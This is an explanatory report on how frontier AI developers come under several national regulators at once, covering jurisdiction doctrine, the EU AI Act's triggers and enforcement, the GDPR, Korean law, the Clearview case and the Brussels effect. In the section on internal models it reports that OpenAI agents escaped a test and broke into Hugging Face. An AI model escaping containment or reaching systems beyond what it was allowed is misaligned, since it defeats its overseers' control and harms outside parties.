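# Frontier AI developers under several national regulators at once

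## How one AI developer comes under several governments

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. Examples include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States, and Alibaba and DeepSeek in China. The models they produce are very large files of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until a computer running them can write prose, produce software, interpret images or carry out long tasks with little supervision. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

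Most of these companies are based in the United States or China, and their users live nearly everywhere. Each company therefore has one home government, in the country where it is based, and many host governments, in the countries where people use its model. The home government has power over the company's offices, staff, bank accounts and usually its model weights, while a host government has power over the customers in its country and sometimes a subsidiary or data centre.

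### The forms in which a model crosses a border

Most people know AI models as chat products. A user in Paris types a question into a website or app, which sends it to a data centre, possibly in another country, and returns the answer. The model's weights stay in the data centre. The developer can see every account, block users from a given country, and change the model overnight.

Programmers usually buy remote access instead, through an API (application programming interface), which lets their own software send requests to the model for a fee. A French bank might build a customer service tool this way. The developer would then reach the bank's customers, who have no dealings with it and might never learn whose model answers them.

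Open-weight models spread furthest because anyone can download the published file and run it on machines the developer does not control. Ordering the developer to withdraw a model later will not recover those copies. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee noted in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that Chinese developers are releasing more of these models, which are easy to adopt and hard to control afterwards.

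A company may also keep a model for its own staff to use in writing code or running research. The model itself then doesn't cross a border, but it may have contributed a great deal to products the company sells abroad.

EU law treats nearly every way of making a model available as "placing on the market". The European Commission's *General FAQ* on its guidelines for AI models lists APIs, downloads, cloud services and integration into applications. The law firm Freshfields, drawing on the Commission's own examples, adds physical copies and chatbots on web pages. It makes no difference whether the user pays. In-house use can also count if it is essential to a service for outsiders or affects the rights of people in the EU. Purely internal use can be exempt, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) does not extend this exemption to the most capable models.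 However, the definition of a general-purpose AI model, reproduced in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. It is therefore debatable how far the law covers a powerful model that a company uses heavily in its own laboratory and never sells.

### Which governments can make demands of one developer

Imagine a company in San Francisco that trains a model in the United States, runs it on servers in Ireland, and has users in Paris, London and Seoul. Any government that wants something from this company needs a ground for applying its law to it. The usual list appears in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a summary of the law by a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. It is an American text, but lawyers elsewhere recognise the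 same main grounds:

- **Territory.** A state may make law for conduct that takes place wholly or in substantial part within its borders, and for people and things present there.
- **Nationality.** A state may make law for what its nationals do, abroad as well as at home. Companies have nationality too, as a rule that of the country where they are incorporated.
- **Effects.** A state may make law for conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, a substantial effect within its borders.

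The Restatement also includes a narrower ground for foreigners' acts against a state's security, and it makes all the grounds subject to limits. The newer Fourth Restatement, as reprinted by the online casebook library H2O, applies the effects ground to conduct that "has a substantial effect" in the territory and omits the phrase about intended effects. The difference hardly matters for a chat product with paying users in a country, since the product already has effects there.

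Applied to the imagined company, the grounds give seven authorities something to say.

| Authority | Link to the company | Main ground | Example of a demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States (federal) | Headquarters and training | Territory, nationality | Cut off foreign users under an export control |
| California | Headquarters | Territory | Publish a safety framework, report serious incidents |
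| Ireland | Servers | Territory | Produce records under a court order |
| European Union | Model on offer in Paris | Territory, effects | Document and test the model |
| France | Users in Paris | Territory, effects | Obey consumer and criminal law |
| United Kingdom | Users in London | Territory, effects | Obey data protection law |
| South Korea | Users in Seoul | Effects | Appoint a local representative, if the company is large enough |

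The Korean entry is based on South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects the Korean market or Korean users. China is not listed because the imagined company does no business there. For a Chinese developer, China would be in the first row as the home government.

This table understates the number of rules. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) explains that within the EU, the AI Act applies cumulatively with data protection, intellectual property, product safety, employment, consumer and criminal law, and that different bodies enforce them. The same guide warns that American state laws may apply to systems used in the EU if the provider is headquartered in that state. A single conversation in Paris can therefore concern officials in both Sacramento and Brussels. Moving the servers from Ireland to Iowa would change little. The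 Irish courts would lose their easiest basis for jurisdiction over the company, but the AI Act would still apply because the company would still offer the model in Paris.

### What four governments require

In the United States, Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 2026 (Morrison Foerster, *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws*, 2026), so the binding safety duties come from the states. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures for advanced models and to report incidents, and it protects employee whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) credits it with inspiring similar laws in New York and Illinois. The laws differ in places, with New York requiring incident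 reports within 72 hours and Illinois requiring outside audits, which the other two states leave optional (CSIS, *Toward a Federal Framework*). All three laws let a state agency accept an equivalent federal standard, if one is created, in place of some state duties.

At the federal level, safety testing is voluntary. CSIS describes a June 2026 executive order that lets companies offer the government access to models before release. It also describes testing agreements between the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Under export control, however, the government can issue binding orders. On 12 June 2026 it issued a directive that blocked non-US citizens from two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. Such an order governs who may use a model but doesn't regulate how the company builds it.

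**The European Union.** CSIS judges that EU rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any American state law. The state laws concentrate on catastrophes, with thresholds such as 50 or 100 deaths or a billion dollars of damage; the EU adds large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights. The central text is the AI Act, whose term for a model able to do many different tasks is "general-purpose AI model". Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text of the basic duties, every provider of such a model must

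- keep technical documentation, including how it trained and tested the model, and give it to the authorities on request;
- give the businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting the wishes of rights holders who have opted out of data mining;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

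A provider from outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it. Providers of free, open-weight models are exempt from this requirement and from the first two duties, unless the model belongs to the most capable class, which the Act describes as posing "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs to this class. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, including by deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses; assess and reduce risks at EU level; report serious incidents without undue delay; and protect both the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The wording does not limit the cybersecurity duty to infrastructure in Europe. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has reached the computing threshold or will reach it.

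These duties are general, and the Code of Practice explains what an adequate evaluation looks like. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the transparency chapter provides a standard form for documenting a model, the copyright chapter sets out practical steps for a compliance policy, and the safety and security chapter describes how to manage systemic risks. This last chapter concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing the Code is voluntary and makes compliance easier to prove. A company that does not sign must still meet the duties and show the Commission by other adequate means that it complies.

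For the first year the duties applied, but breaches could not be punished. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these providers, began enforcement on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. By November, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had had, where the incidents affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. Both companies are American, and the Commission is a host authority for both.

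**The United Kingdom.** Britain has no frontier AI statute. Its well-regarded testing body, the AI Security Institute, relies on developers' voluntary cooperation to examine models. The Commons committee pointed out in November 2026 that this cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor disclosure of incidents. It listed ten gaps, including the lack of any power to halt a deployment. General laws, such as those on data protection, still bind developers with British users. Ministers have sent mixed signals about going further. In October the minister for AI, Narayan, promised to "legislate wherever necessary" in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (2026). In December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for compulsory independent testing, as reported in Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026).

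**China.** China's AI rules apply mainly to services offered to the public. The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, bind anyone who offers generative AI to the public in mainland China. A provider whose service could sway public opinion must pass a security assessment and register its algorithm with the authorities, and it is responsible for what the model produces, including political content. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated material. The Measures do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public in China, so they barely address how a model is trained or used inside a laboratory. China's AI Safety Governance Framework covers dangers such as loss of control over a model, but it is guidance, not law.

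### Why rules reach further than enforcement

The grounds of territory, nationality and effects apply only to making rules. A guide from the American Society of International Law (ASIL) follows the Third Restatement in dividing jurisdiction into three powers. Jurisdiction to prescribe is a country's ability to make its law applicable to persons or conduct. Jurisdiction to adjudicate is its ability to subject persons or things to its courts or tribunals. Jurisdiction to enforce is its ability to compel compliance or punish disobedience.

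The classic case on the difference is the *Lotus*, which the Permanent Court of International Justice decided in 1927. The French steamer *Lotus* had collided with a Turkish ship on the high seas, killing eight people, and Turkey prosecuted the French officer of the watch. The court allowed the prosecution. It held that states have wide freedom to apply their laws to events outside their borders, but may not exercise their power in any form on another state's territory unless some rule permits it. Turkey could try the officer because the *Lotus* had sailed on to Constantinople. If the ship had returned to France, Turkish law would have been the same, but Turkey could not have arrested him there.

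Any number of states can regulate the same model at once, but a frontier developer often doesn't need a presence in those states. To enforce its rules, a state needs something within its reach to act against, and courts are generally unwilling to collect another country's regulatory fines. Under the AI Act, a fine can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026), so the imagined company's sales in Seoul and Texas would count towards the total. If the company refused to pay, the EU would have to collect from what it has in Europe, such as a subsidiary, a bank balance, or money that European customers owe it. If the company had no assets in South Korea, the government there could only act against local partners or restrict access to the service. Blocking the company's website would do little about weights that people have already downloaded.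 The United States government can enforce its rules more easily because the company's directors live within reach of its courts.

The Commons committee remarked that most of the leading developers are "outwith the UK's jurisdictional reach". That is true of enforcement at their headquarters, but Parliament can still make rules for companies that sell in the UK, as the committee's own call for statutory powers over access to models assumes. Parliament could require any company that sells a model in London to submit it for testing first, but it could not make the company keep selling there. Reynolds objected to compulsory testing on similar grounds, warning that Britain could lose access to technology that others develop if it acted alone.

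## What brings a foreign developer under a country's law

International law lets a government legislate on the grounds of territory, nationality and effects, but these grounds alone impose no duties on anyone. A company in San Francisco has duties under EU or South Korean law only if it meets a condition set by a statute there, such as making a sale or having a user in that jurisdiction. Legislators have some freedom in choosing this condition, the law's trigger, and their choice decides most of the hard cases.

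### The AI Act's triggers, step by step

Article 2(1) of the AI Act lists whom the Act covers. Three of its entries matter to a developer outside the EU.

Point (a) covers providers that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, and providers that place an AI system on that market or put one into service there, wherever they are based. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) explains how these terms are defined. A provider is anyone who develops a model or system, or has one developed, and then markets it under their own name, for money or free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time, and making it available means supplying it for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity. The imagined company from San Francisco meets this test because it developed its model and supplies it to people in Paris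 as a business. It doesn't matter where the company has its offices and servers or where it trained the model.

Point (b) covers deployers, meaning those who use an AI system in their work, if they are established or located in the EU. The French bank that builds a customer service tool on the company's model is a deployer. The company itself may also be one if it has an office in Dublin whose staff use its systems.

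Point (c) reaches furthest, covering providers and deployers outside the EU where "the output produced by the AI system is used in the Union". The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, give the example of a European firm that hires a contractor abroad, who runs the AI system there and sends back only the results. Without point (c), the European firm could avoid the rules by outsourcing the work. The recital refers to output *intended* for use in the EU, but the article doesn't contain that word. If a client forwards a foreign firm's AI-generated report to Madrid without telling the firm, the firm therefore can't be sure whether the Act applies to it.

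Point (c) mentions only AI systems. In the Act, a model is the trained core, and a system is the product people use, which combines the model with an interface and other software. The duties to document, evaluate and report on general-purpose models fall on providers of models, and Article 2 covers those providers only when they place a model on the market. If someone writes a report with a chatbot in California and emails it to Paris, that alone does not put the model's developer under those duties.

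A non-EU provider must appoint an authorised representative in writing before it places a model on the market. Under Article 54, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keeps a copy for ten years, and answers the AI Office, which may contact the representative instead of the provider. A representative who believes the provider is breaking the Act must resign and tell the AI Office why. The AI Office therefore has a contact in Europe who must respond to it, but it can't collect the provider's fines from the representative, because the Act imposes them on the provider.

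### Two other designs: the GDPR and South Korea

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, uses different triggers. Article 3(1) covers any company that handles personal data in the context of the activities of an establishment in the EU, even if the computers are elsewhere. Article 3(2) adds companies with no establishment there if they offer goods or services, paid or free, to people in the EU or monitor their behaviour. For offers, regulators look for signs that the company intends to serve people in the EU, such as a local language or currency; a website that is simply accessible there does not meet the test. Monitoring can bring a company under the law even if it has no European customers. Companies covered by Article 3(2) must usually appoint a representative too. In 2021 the High Court in London rejected an attempt to sue a representative for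 the foreign company's alleged breaches, so here too the representative is mostly a point of contact.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, with its effects test, has the broadest wording of the three, but it requires only large foreign companies to appoint a domestic representative. These are companies with at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) in worldwide revenue, 10 billion won in Korean AI sales, or a daily average of a million Korean users. The representative's tasks include filing the results of the company's safety measures with the ministry. If the representative breaks the rules, the law treats the company as having broken them. A company that fails to appoint one can be fined up to 30 million won (about $20,000), though the government promised not to collect fines for at least the first year.

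| Law | Trigger for a company abroad | Local representative | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act (general-purpose models) | Placing a model on the EU market | Required, with an exemption for some open models | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| GDPR | Offering goods or services to people in the EU, or monitoring their behaviour there | Required, unless the processing is occasional and low-risk | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
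| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Conduct that affects the Korean market or users | Required above the size thresholds | 30 million won |

### Free downloads and other firms' products

Suppose a developer in Hangzhou posts a model's weights on a public website for free. The AI Act still applies if the release is part of a commercial activity. Giving away a model to attract customers for a cloud service counts as commercial activity, but a hobbyist's release probably does not. The developer may qualify for the Act's exemption for open models. EuroProspects points out that the Act never formally defines open-source AI and instead sets two conditions: a permissive free licence and public disclosure of the technical components. Posting the weights is therefore not enough to qualify. A licence that forbids commercial use fails the first condition, and the developer then needs a representative and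 full documentation.

The GDPR fits this case badly. Someone in Lyon who runs a downloaded model on their own machine sends the developer no data, so the developer isn't handling that person's data. But the developer collected enormous amounts of text to train the model, some of it about people in Europe. The Clearview litigation, described below, has some bearing on whether such collection can count as monitoring those people's behaviour.

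When a model is available only through another firm's product, it may be unclear who the provider is. CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains that the provider of the model and the provider of the system can be different companies, each with its own duties. The French bank's case is simple because the developer supplied the model to a customer in the EU and is therefore the model's provider. It is harder if the developer sells only to an American software company, which builds the model into a product and sells that product in Europe. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 still treat the developer as having placed the model on the EU market, unless it has clearly and unequivocally excluded distribution and use in the EU. If it has excluded them, the software company becomes the model's provider.

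One sentence in a licence can therefore move the duties to a company that did not train the model and may not know what went into it. Under the guidelines, a company also becomes the provider of a *modified* model if the modification used more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Very few customers could afford that for a frontier model. These are the Commission's interpretations, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

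### Models that never leave the company

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role to a research model that the company used only internally. Andrš (2026) starts from that finding in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* and argues that the AI Act may apply to a model that a company deploys internally and never releases, and that companies cannot assume otherwise. She considers the question especially important because developers increasingly use AI systems in-house to build the next ones.

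The case for this conclusion depends on reading several provisions together. Pistillo, who works at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, had set out a version of it in December 2025. Its premises are these:

1. A developer can become the provider of an AI *system* by putting it into service. It doesn't have to sell anything.
2. Putting into service includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". Pistillo reads "supply" as making available, so a company that gives its own staff access has supplied the system to itself.
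3. The definition of an AI system contains no condition about who uses it, so a tool for employees counts as much as a product.
4. The staff of a frontier developer do not use a bare model. They use one that the company has built into a system, with tools and permissions. According to Apollo Research, Recital 97 means that a model integrated in this way counts as placed on the market. The argument needs this step, because Article 2 has no "putting into service" trigger for models.
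5. The research exceptions are too narrow to undo the result. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems developed and put into service for the *sole* purpose of scientific research and development. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that come before a model or system is on the market or in service. A model that also reviews the company's security or writes code for its products has other purposes and is already in service.

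The recitals support the fifth premise. In the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, any other AI system a company may use for research "should remain subject to the provisions of this Regulation".

The second premise looks weaker for an American laboratory because of the words "in the Union". If all the researchers are in San Francisco, their use of the model is not in the Union. Pistillo could also rely on points (b) and (c), for instance if staff at a European office use the system or if its output ends up in Europe. But those points concern systems, so the duties for models would then apply only if the fourth premise holds. That premise relies on a recital, and EU courts use recitals to interpret articles, not to add to them.

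Lawyers on the other side start from the EU AI Act's definitions. Huxiu's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a Chinese legal commentary, notes that the definition of a general-purpose model excludes pre-market research, that a provider is someone who places a model on the market, and that placing on the market means first supply in the EU. On this reading, the developer of a model that is never released has no duties under the Act. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity", according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). He called it a stretch to say that a company has put an agent into service when the agent escapes during development.

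Scannell and Pistillo disagree less than they seem to, because Pistillo also places testing outside the Act if it comes before internal deployment. For OpenAI's research model, much may therefore depend on whether staff were already using it for ordinary work when the company ran the test.

The Commission has offered a third position through an unnamed official, who told Euronews that it would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable once a model escapes and affects the EU market. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. The policy is sensible enough, but it is difficult to read into Article 2, because the official describes an effects test and the EU legislature did not write one for models. South Korea's legislature did, so an escaped agent that harmed Korean users would be a fairly easy case under the Korean wording.

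The Commission has a better argument for models that reach the market. It told Soares (2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*) that a provider's duty to assess and reduce systemic risk runs from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. So if a company releases a model in October, the AI Office can examine what went wrong with it in July. That argument doesn't cover a research model that is never released. Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that there is no clear consensus on how the Office's powers apply to models still in testing, because the Act is product legislation built around bringing things to market.

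Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face break-in under the Act, but that future incidents may escape the duty. California, OpenAI's home state, avoids much of this difficulty and for now has the clearer law, because SB 53 expressly requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models.

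### What the AI Office can demand

Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to use four powers against providers, wherever they are based. It can request documents and information. If the documents don't settle whether a provider complies, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, with access through an API or to the source code. The Commission can then require the provider to comply, to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict the model on the EU market, withdraw it or recall it. It can also impose fines.

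The 3 percent limit on fines exceeds the €15 million limit once turnover passes €500 million, so only the percentage matters for the largest developers. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of €600 million. The Commission can also fine a provider for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model. Otherwise, a developer with something to hide could benefit from not cooperating. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, if a company ignores a first request, the Commission can issue a second, and it can fine the company if that also goes unanswered.

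Enforcement has practical limits. The Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, considers market restriction one of the strongest tools in the Act, but he told Soares that a provider can respond by saying it has shut down the model and now uses another.

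Before August the Office had to rely on developers' goodwill, with uneven results. OpenAI offered the Commission access to one of its models. The Commission also tried to get access to Anthropic's Mythos, which the company considered too dangerous to release publicly because of its hacking abilities, but did not succeed. CEPS's *Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic first shared Mythos with selected organisations, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, and by mid-June also with ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. But ENISA got the model through a programme whose members Anthropic chose, and it does not supervise model providers under the AI Act.

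Mätzler, whose firm acts as a representative for model providers, notes that the Office headed its first formal requests, dated 24 August, "Simple request for information" and sent extra questions to providers of models with systemic risk. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Euractiv that the recipients included some developers of the most advanced models, but she did not name them. She said the Commission had left out some providers because it was already in close contact with them.

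On safety, the Commission asked how developers protect their models and physical infrastructure so that neither people nor an AI can steal the weights. It also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. In October Virkkunen added that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). The Commission sent separate requests about copyright to more than 30 developers that had not published the required summary of their training data or had not answered informal questions about it.

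The AI Office's requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents became public in October. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the Office judged them insufficient, according to Euronews. The clearest effect of the Office's new powers so far is that it can insist on a better answer when the first is unsatisfactory, which it could not do in the spring.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that there was still no finding against either company by 6 December. A Commission spokesperson said the Commission was assessing their replies. Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January, and thought the Commission might treat the incidents as a failure to assess risk during internal research. If it does, the dispute over unreleased models will probably go to court.

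### Clearview AI, a company with nothing in Europe

OpenAI and Anthropic, which have European customers, replied to regulators. The Clearview AI case shows how much a regulator can do when a foreign company chooses not to reply. Clearview, based in New York, copied billions of photographs of faces from websites and social media and built a search engine for police forces. Police can submit a picture of a stranger and receive matching images with links to their sources. Clearview had no office in the EU and maintained that it had no customers there. European regulators held that the GDPR still applied because Clearview was monitoring people in Europe, which can bring a foreign company under the law even if it has no customers in the EU.

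The Italian, Greek and French data protection authorities each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. The French authority also ordered it to stop collecting data on people in France and to delete what it had, then added a €5.2 million penalty in 2023 when Clearview failed to show that it had complied. The Dutch authority fined it €30.5 million in 2024. These penalties total €95.7 million, and as far as is publicly known, Clearview has paid none of them. It did not contest the Dutch decision through the ordinary objection procedure, and its chief legal officer called the decision unenforceable.

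In Britain, by contrast, Clearview contested jurisdiction. The Information Commissioner fined it about £7.5 million in May 2022 and ordered it to delete UK residents' data. In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal overturned both decisions. It accepted that Clearview's work was related to monitoring people's behaviour in the UK, which is normally enough for the law to apply to a company abroad. But Clearview's customers were by then all foreign police and security agencies, and the tribunal held that the activities of foreign governments fell outside data protection law.

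The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that the exclusion does not cover a private company merely because its customers are foreign states. It also read "monitoring" broadly, so that automatically collecting and sorting images for possible later use can qualify even if nobody is actively watching the people in them. The tribunal then sent the case back for a decision on the rest of Clearview's appeal. More than three years after the fine, the parties had argued only about whether the law applied, which is a separate issue from whether the fine could be collected.

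The broad reading of monitoring might matter to AI developers that gather web pages about people in Britain or the EU. The analogy is imperfect, because Clearview collected faces to identify people, whereas a language model's developer mostly wants the text.

European regulators and campaigners have turned to Clearview's users and managers, who may be easier to reach than the company itself. Sweden's regulator fined the Swedish police about €250,000 in 2021 for using Clearview. The Dutch authority warned Dutch organisations against using it and said it would examine whether Clearview's directors could be personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against the company and its managers, who could then face arrest if they travelled to Europe. Similarly, Turkey could not arrest the French officer in the *Lotus* case until his ship reached Constantinople.

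Clearview settled a class action in the United States, its home country, where courts could enforce orders against it directly. The claims included breaches of Illinois's biometric privacy law. In 2025 a federal judge in Chicago approved the settlement, which gives the people in Clearview's database a 23 percent stake in the company, a share then worth around $50 million.

Unlike Clearview, most frontier developers earn money in Europe and would lose it by defying the Commission. A developer that publishes open weights from abroad and sells nothing in the EU most resembles Clearview. The AI Act applies to it if the release is part of a commercial activity, but the Commission would have little to collect a fine from.

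## Whether developers carry EU rules to the rest of the world

The AI Act binds the imagined San Francisco company because the company offers its model in Paris, but it imposes no duties towards a customer in Jakarta. If the company tests its model to satisfy the AI Office and then sells the same model everywhere, the customer in Jakarta still gets a model tested to EU rules, although no Indonesian law requires this. Anu Bradford, a professor at Columbia Law School, named this pattern in *The Brussels Effect* (2012). The effect is *de facto* when companies apply EU rules outside the EU although no law there requires it, and *de jure* when other governments adopt laws modelled on the EU's.

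Phone chargers are a familiar example. In 2022 the EU passed a law requiring new phones sold there to use the USB-C socket by the end of 2024. Apple, which had used its own socket, switched iPhones to USB-C worldwide, though it could have done so for Europe alone.

The EU can spread its rules abroad without treaties or threats. According to Bradford (2014), in *Exporting Standards*, companies often follow EU rules they would not have chosen because losing European customers or running two production lines would cost more. She built on an older idea, the "California effect", in which manufacturers met California's strict rules to sell there, then used the same design across the United States.

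### Bradford's five conditions

Bradford sets five conditions for a jurisdiction's rules to spread in this way. In an interview with the Revue Européenne du Droit, she called them cumulative, so a jurisdiction must meet all of them.

A company adjusts to a foreign rule when access to the market is worth more than the cost of adjusting, which depends on how much it sells there and whether it could sell elsewhere instead. American carmakers sold almost no cars in the EU, so an EU directive on recyclable parts and toxic metals barely affected them. Korean and Japanese carmakers, which had many European customers, followed it. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) estimated that the EU made up at least 15 percent of the world AI market, based on rough indicators such as spending and share of world GDP. A market of that size gives American developers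 good reason to stay. A Chinese developer that earns most of its money at home has less to lose by leaving, as does any company that releases its model weights for free and earns little in Europe.

The second condition is regulatory capacity, meaning institutions that can write competent rules and punish companies that break them. The AI Office has strong legal powers but few staff. In October 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported criticism within Europe of the pace and resourcing of enforcement. *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims* (Martino Lena, 2026) argues that providers still partly define the key terms, such as "frontier" and "safe", in the rules the Office has to enforce. More staff would not solve that problem. A company that supplies much of a rule's content can apply the rule worldwide without changing much of what it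 does.

The rules must also be strict, because a company that meets the strictest standard usually meets the laxer ones too. Bradford traces the EU's strictness to the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act before they can measure a risk exactly. American agencies must first quantify the risk and show that the benefits of acting outweigh the costs. The AI Act is stricter than any binding federal safety rule in the United States, but the gap between it and state laws is smaller, and California's rules are clearer than the EU's about models used only inside a company. Bradford foresaw that when different jurisdictions are strictest on different points, a company that cannot separate its markets may have to meet a combination of rules that no single regulator required. A developer that reports incidents within New York's 72 hours, pays for Illinois's outside audit and carries out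 the EU's evaluations would be meeting such a combination.

Fourth, the rule must target people or things that cannot easily move away, which Bradford calls inelastic targets. Traders can avoid a tax on financial transactions by trading in another city, and a shipowner can register a ship under another flag, but consumers, including people who use chatbots, rarely emigrate to avoid a product rule. Siegmann and Anderljung think that business customers are more mobile, since some could move the affected work to an office outside the EU. A developer could not avoid the rules by moving its laboratory, since its duties depend on where it offers the model.

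These four conditions explain why a company obeys the EU in Europe. For the rule to go further, the company must also find it impractical or too expensive to treat Europe separately, a condition that Bradford calls non-divisibility. She describes three forms:

- **Legal.** In 2001 the EU prohibited the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, which the American authorities had cleared. Two companies can't merge in one country and stay separate in another, so the deal was dead everywhere.
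- **Technical.** Google had trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe, so it adjusted its worldwide operations to European privacy rules.
- **Economic.** Dow Chemical brought all its production into line with EU chemicals law, because separate production for each market would have cost more.

Film distributors, by contrast, sold DVDs with regional codes, and employers pay different minimum wages in different countries without difficulty. Bradford adds that technical non-divisibility may not last, because it gives companies a reason to invent ways to separate their markets.

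### A simple cost comparison

Siegmann and Anderljung turned the last condition into a decision in two steps. A company first decides whether to stay in the EU. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the EU-compliant product everywhere or keep a second version for other markets. Their full comparison includes revenue, fixed costs and costs that grow with the number of customers, but four quantities are enough to show how it works:

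- *v* is the developer's profit in the EU before it pays for the rule.
- *c* is the cost of complying for the EU.
- *g* is the extra cost of applying the rule elsewhere too, including sales lost if customers there like the product less.
- *d* is the cost of building and running a separate EU version, including the cost of working out which customers should get it.

Applying the rule worldwide leaves the developer with *v − c − g* from this decision. A separate EU version leaves it with *v − c − d*, and leaving the EU gives it nothing. The rule therefore spreads only if *g* is less than *d* and *c + g* is less than *v*.

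The numbers below are invented. They could be millions of euros a year.

| Rule | v | c | g | d | Apply worldwide | Separate EU version | Leave | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 120 | 920 | 830 | 0 | Worldwide |
| Content filter | 1,000 | 50 | 30 | 5 | 920 | 945 | 0 | Separate |

The two rules differ only in *d*. A developer would have to train and run two models to sell an evaluated one in Europe and an unevaluated one elsewhere, but it needs little more than a setting linked to the user's country to filter answers only in Europe.

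Together, the two conditions require *g* to be smaller than both *d* and *v − c*. For the safety evaluation, these limits are 120 and 950, so the cost of splitting the product sets the lower limit. Doubling the EU market would therefore not make the developer accept a higher *g*, but a cheaper way of splitting the product could stop the rule from spreading. Once a market is large enough to keep a company in it, how far its rules spread depends on how costly the product is to split.

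A different developer that earns only 60 in the EU would make a loss of 20 if it applied the evaluation worldwide and 110 if it made a separate version, so it would leave the EU market. It would stay under the filter rule, because a separate version would still earn it 5. A rule that is hard to split is therefore more likely to spread through companies with large European sales, but also to drive away companies with small ones. The legal scholar Kai Purnhagen and the economist Justus Wesseler have used the term "Icarus effect" for this kind of failure, in which the EU asks for more than access to its market is worth. In practice, a developer can also withhold a single product or release it late, which costs less than leaving.

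A rule that developers could easily follow only in Europe may still spread if complying worldwide is cheap enough. If a notice costs less to show worldwide than to show only in Europe, the developer will show it to everyone. Siegmann and Anderljung cite a finding that 58 percent of popular websites offered American users both the GDPR's right to delete their data and its right to take it elsewhere, although websites can usually tell which country a visitor is in.

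### Which parts of an AI product a developer can split

Siegmann and Anderljung use "early forking" for a change that a company has to make near the start of development. If a rule affects the training data, a company that wants two versions has to do every later step twice. If the rule affects only the finished product, the company can make the change late and cheaply. Tesla, for example, limited its Autopilot driving system in Europe with a software update to meet new rules there, and left its cars elsewhere unchanged.

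The same reasoning can be applied to each part of a frontier developer's product:

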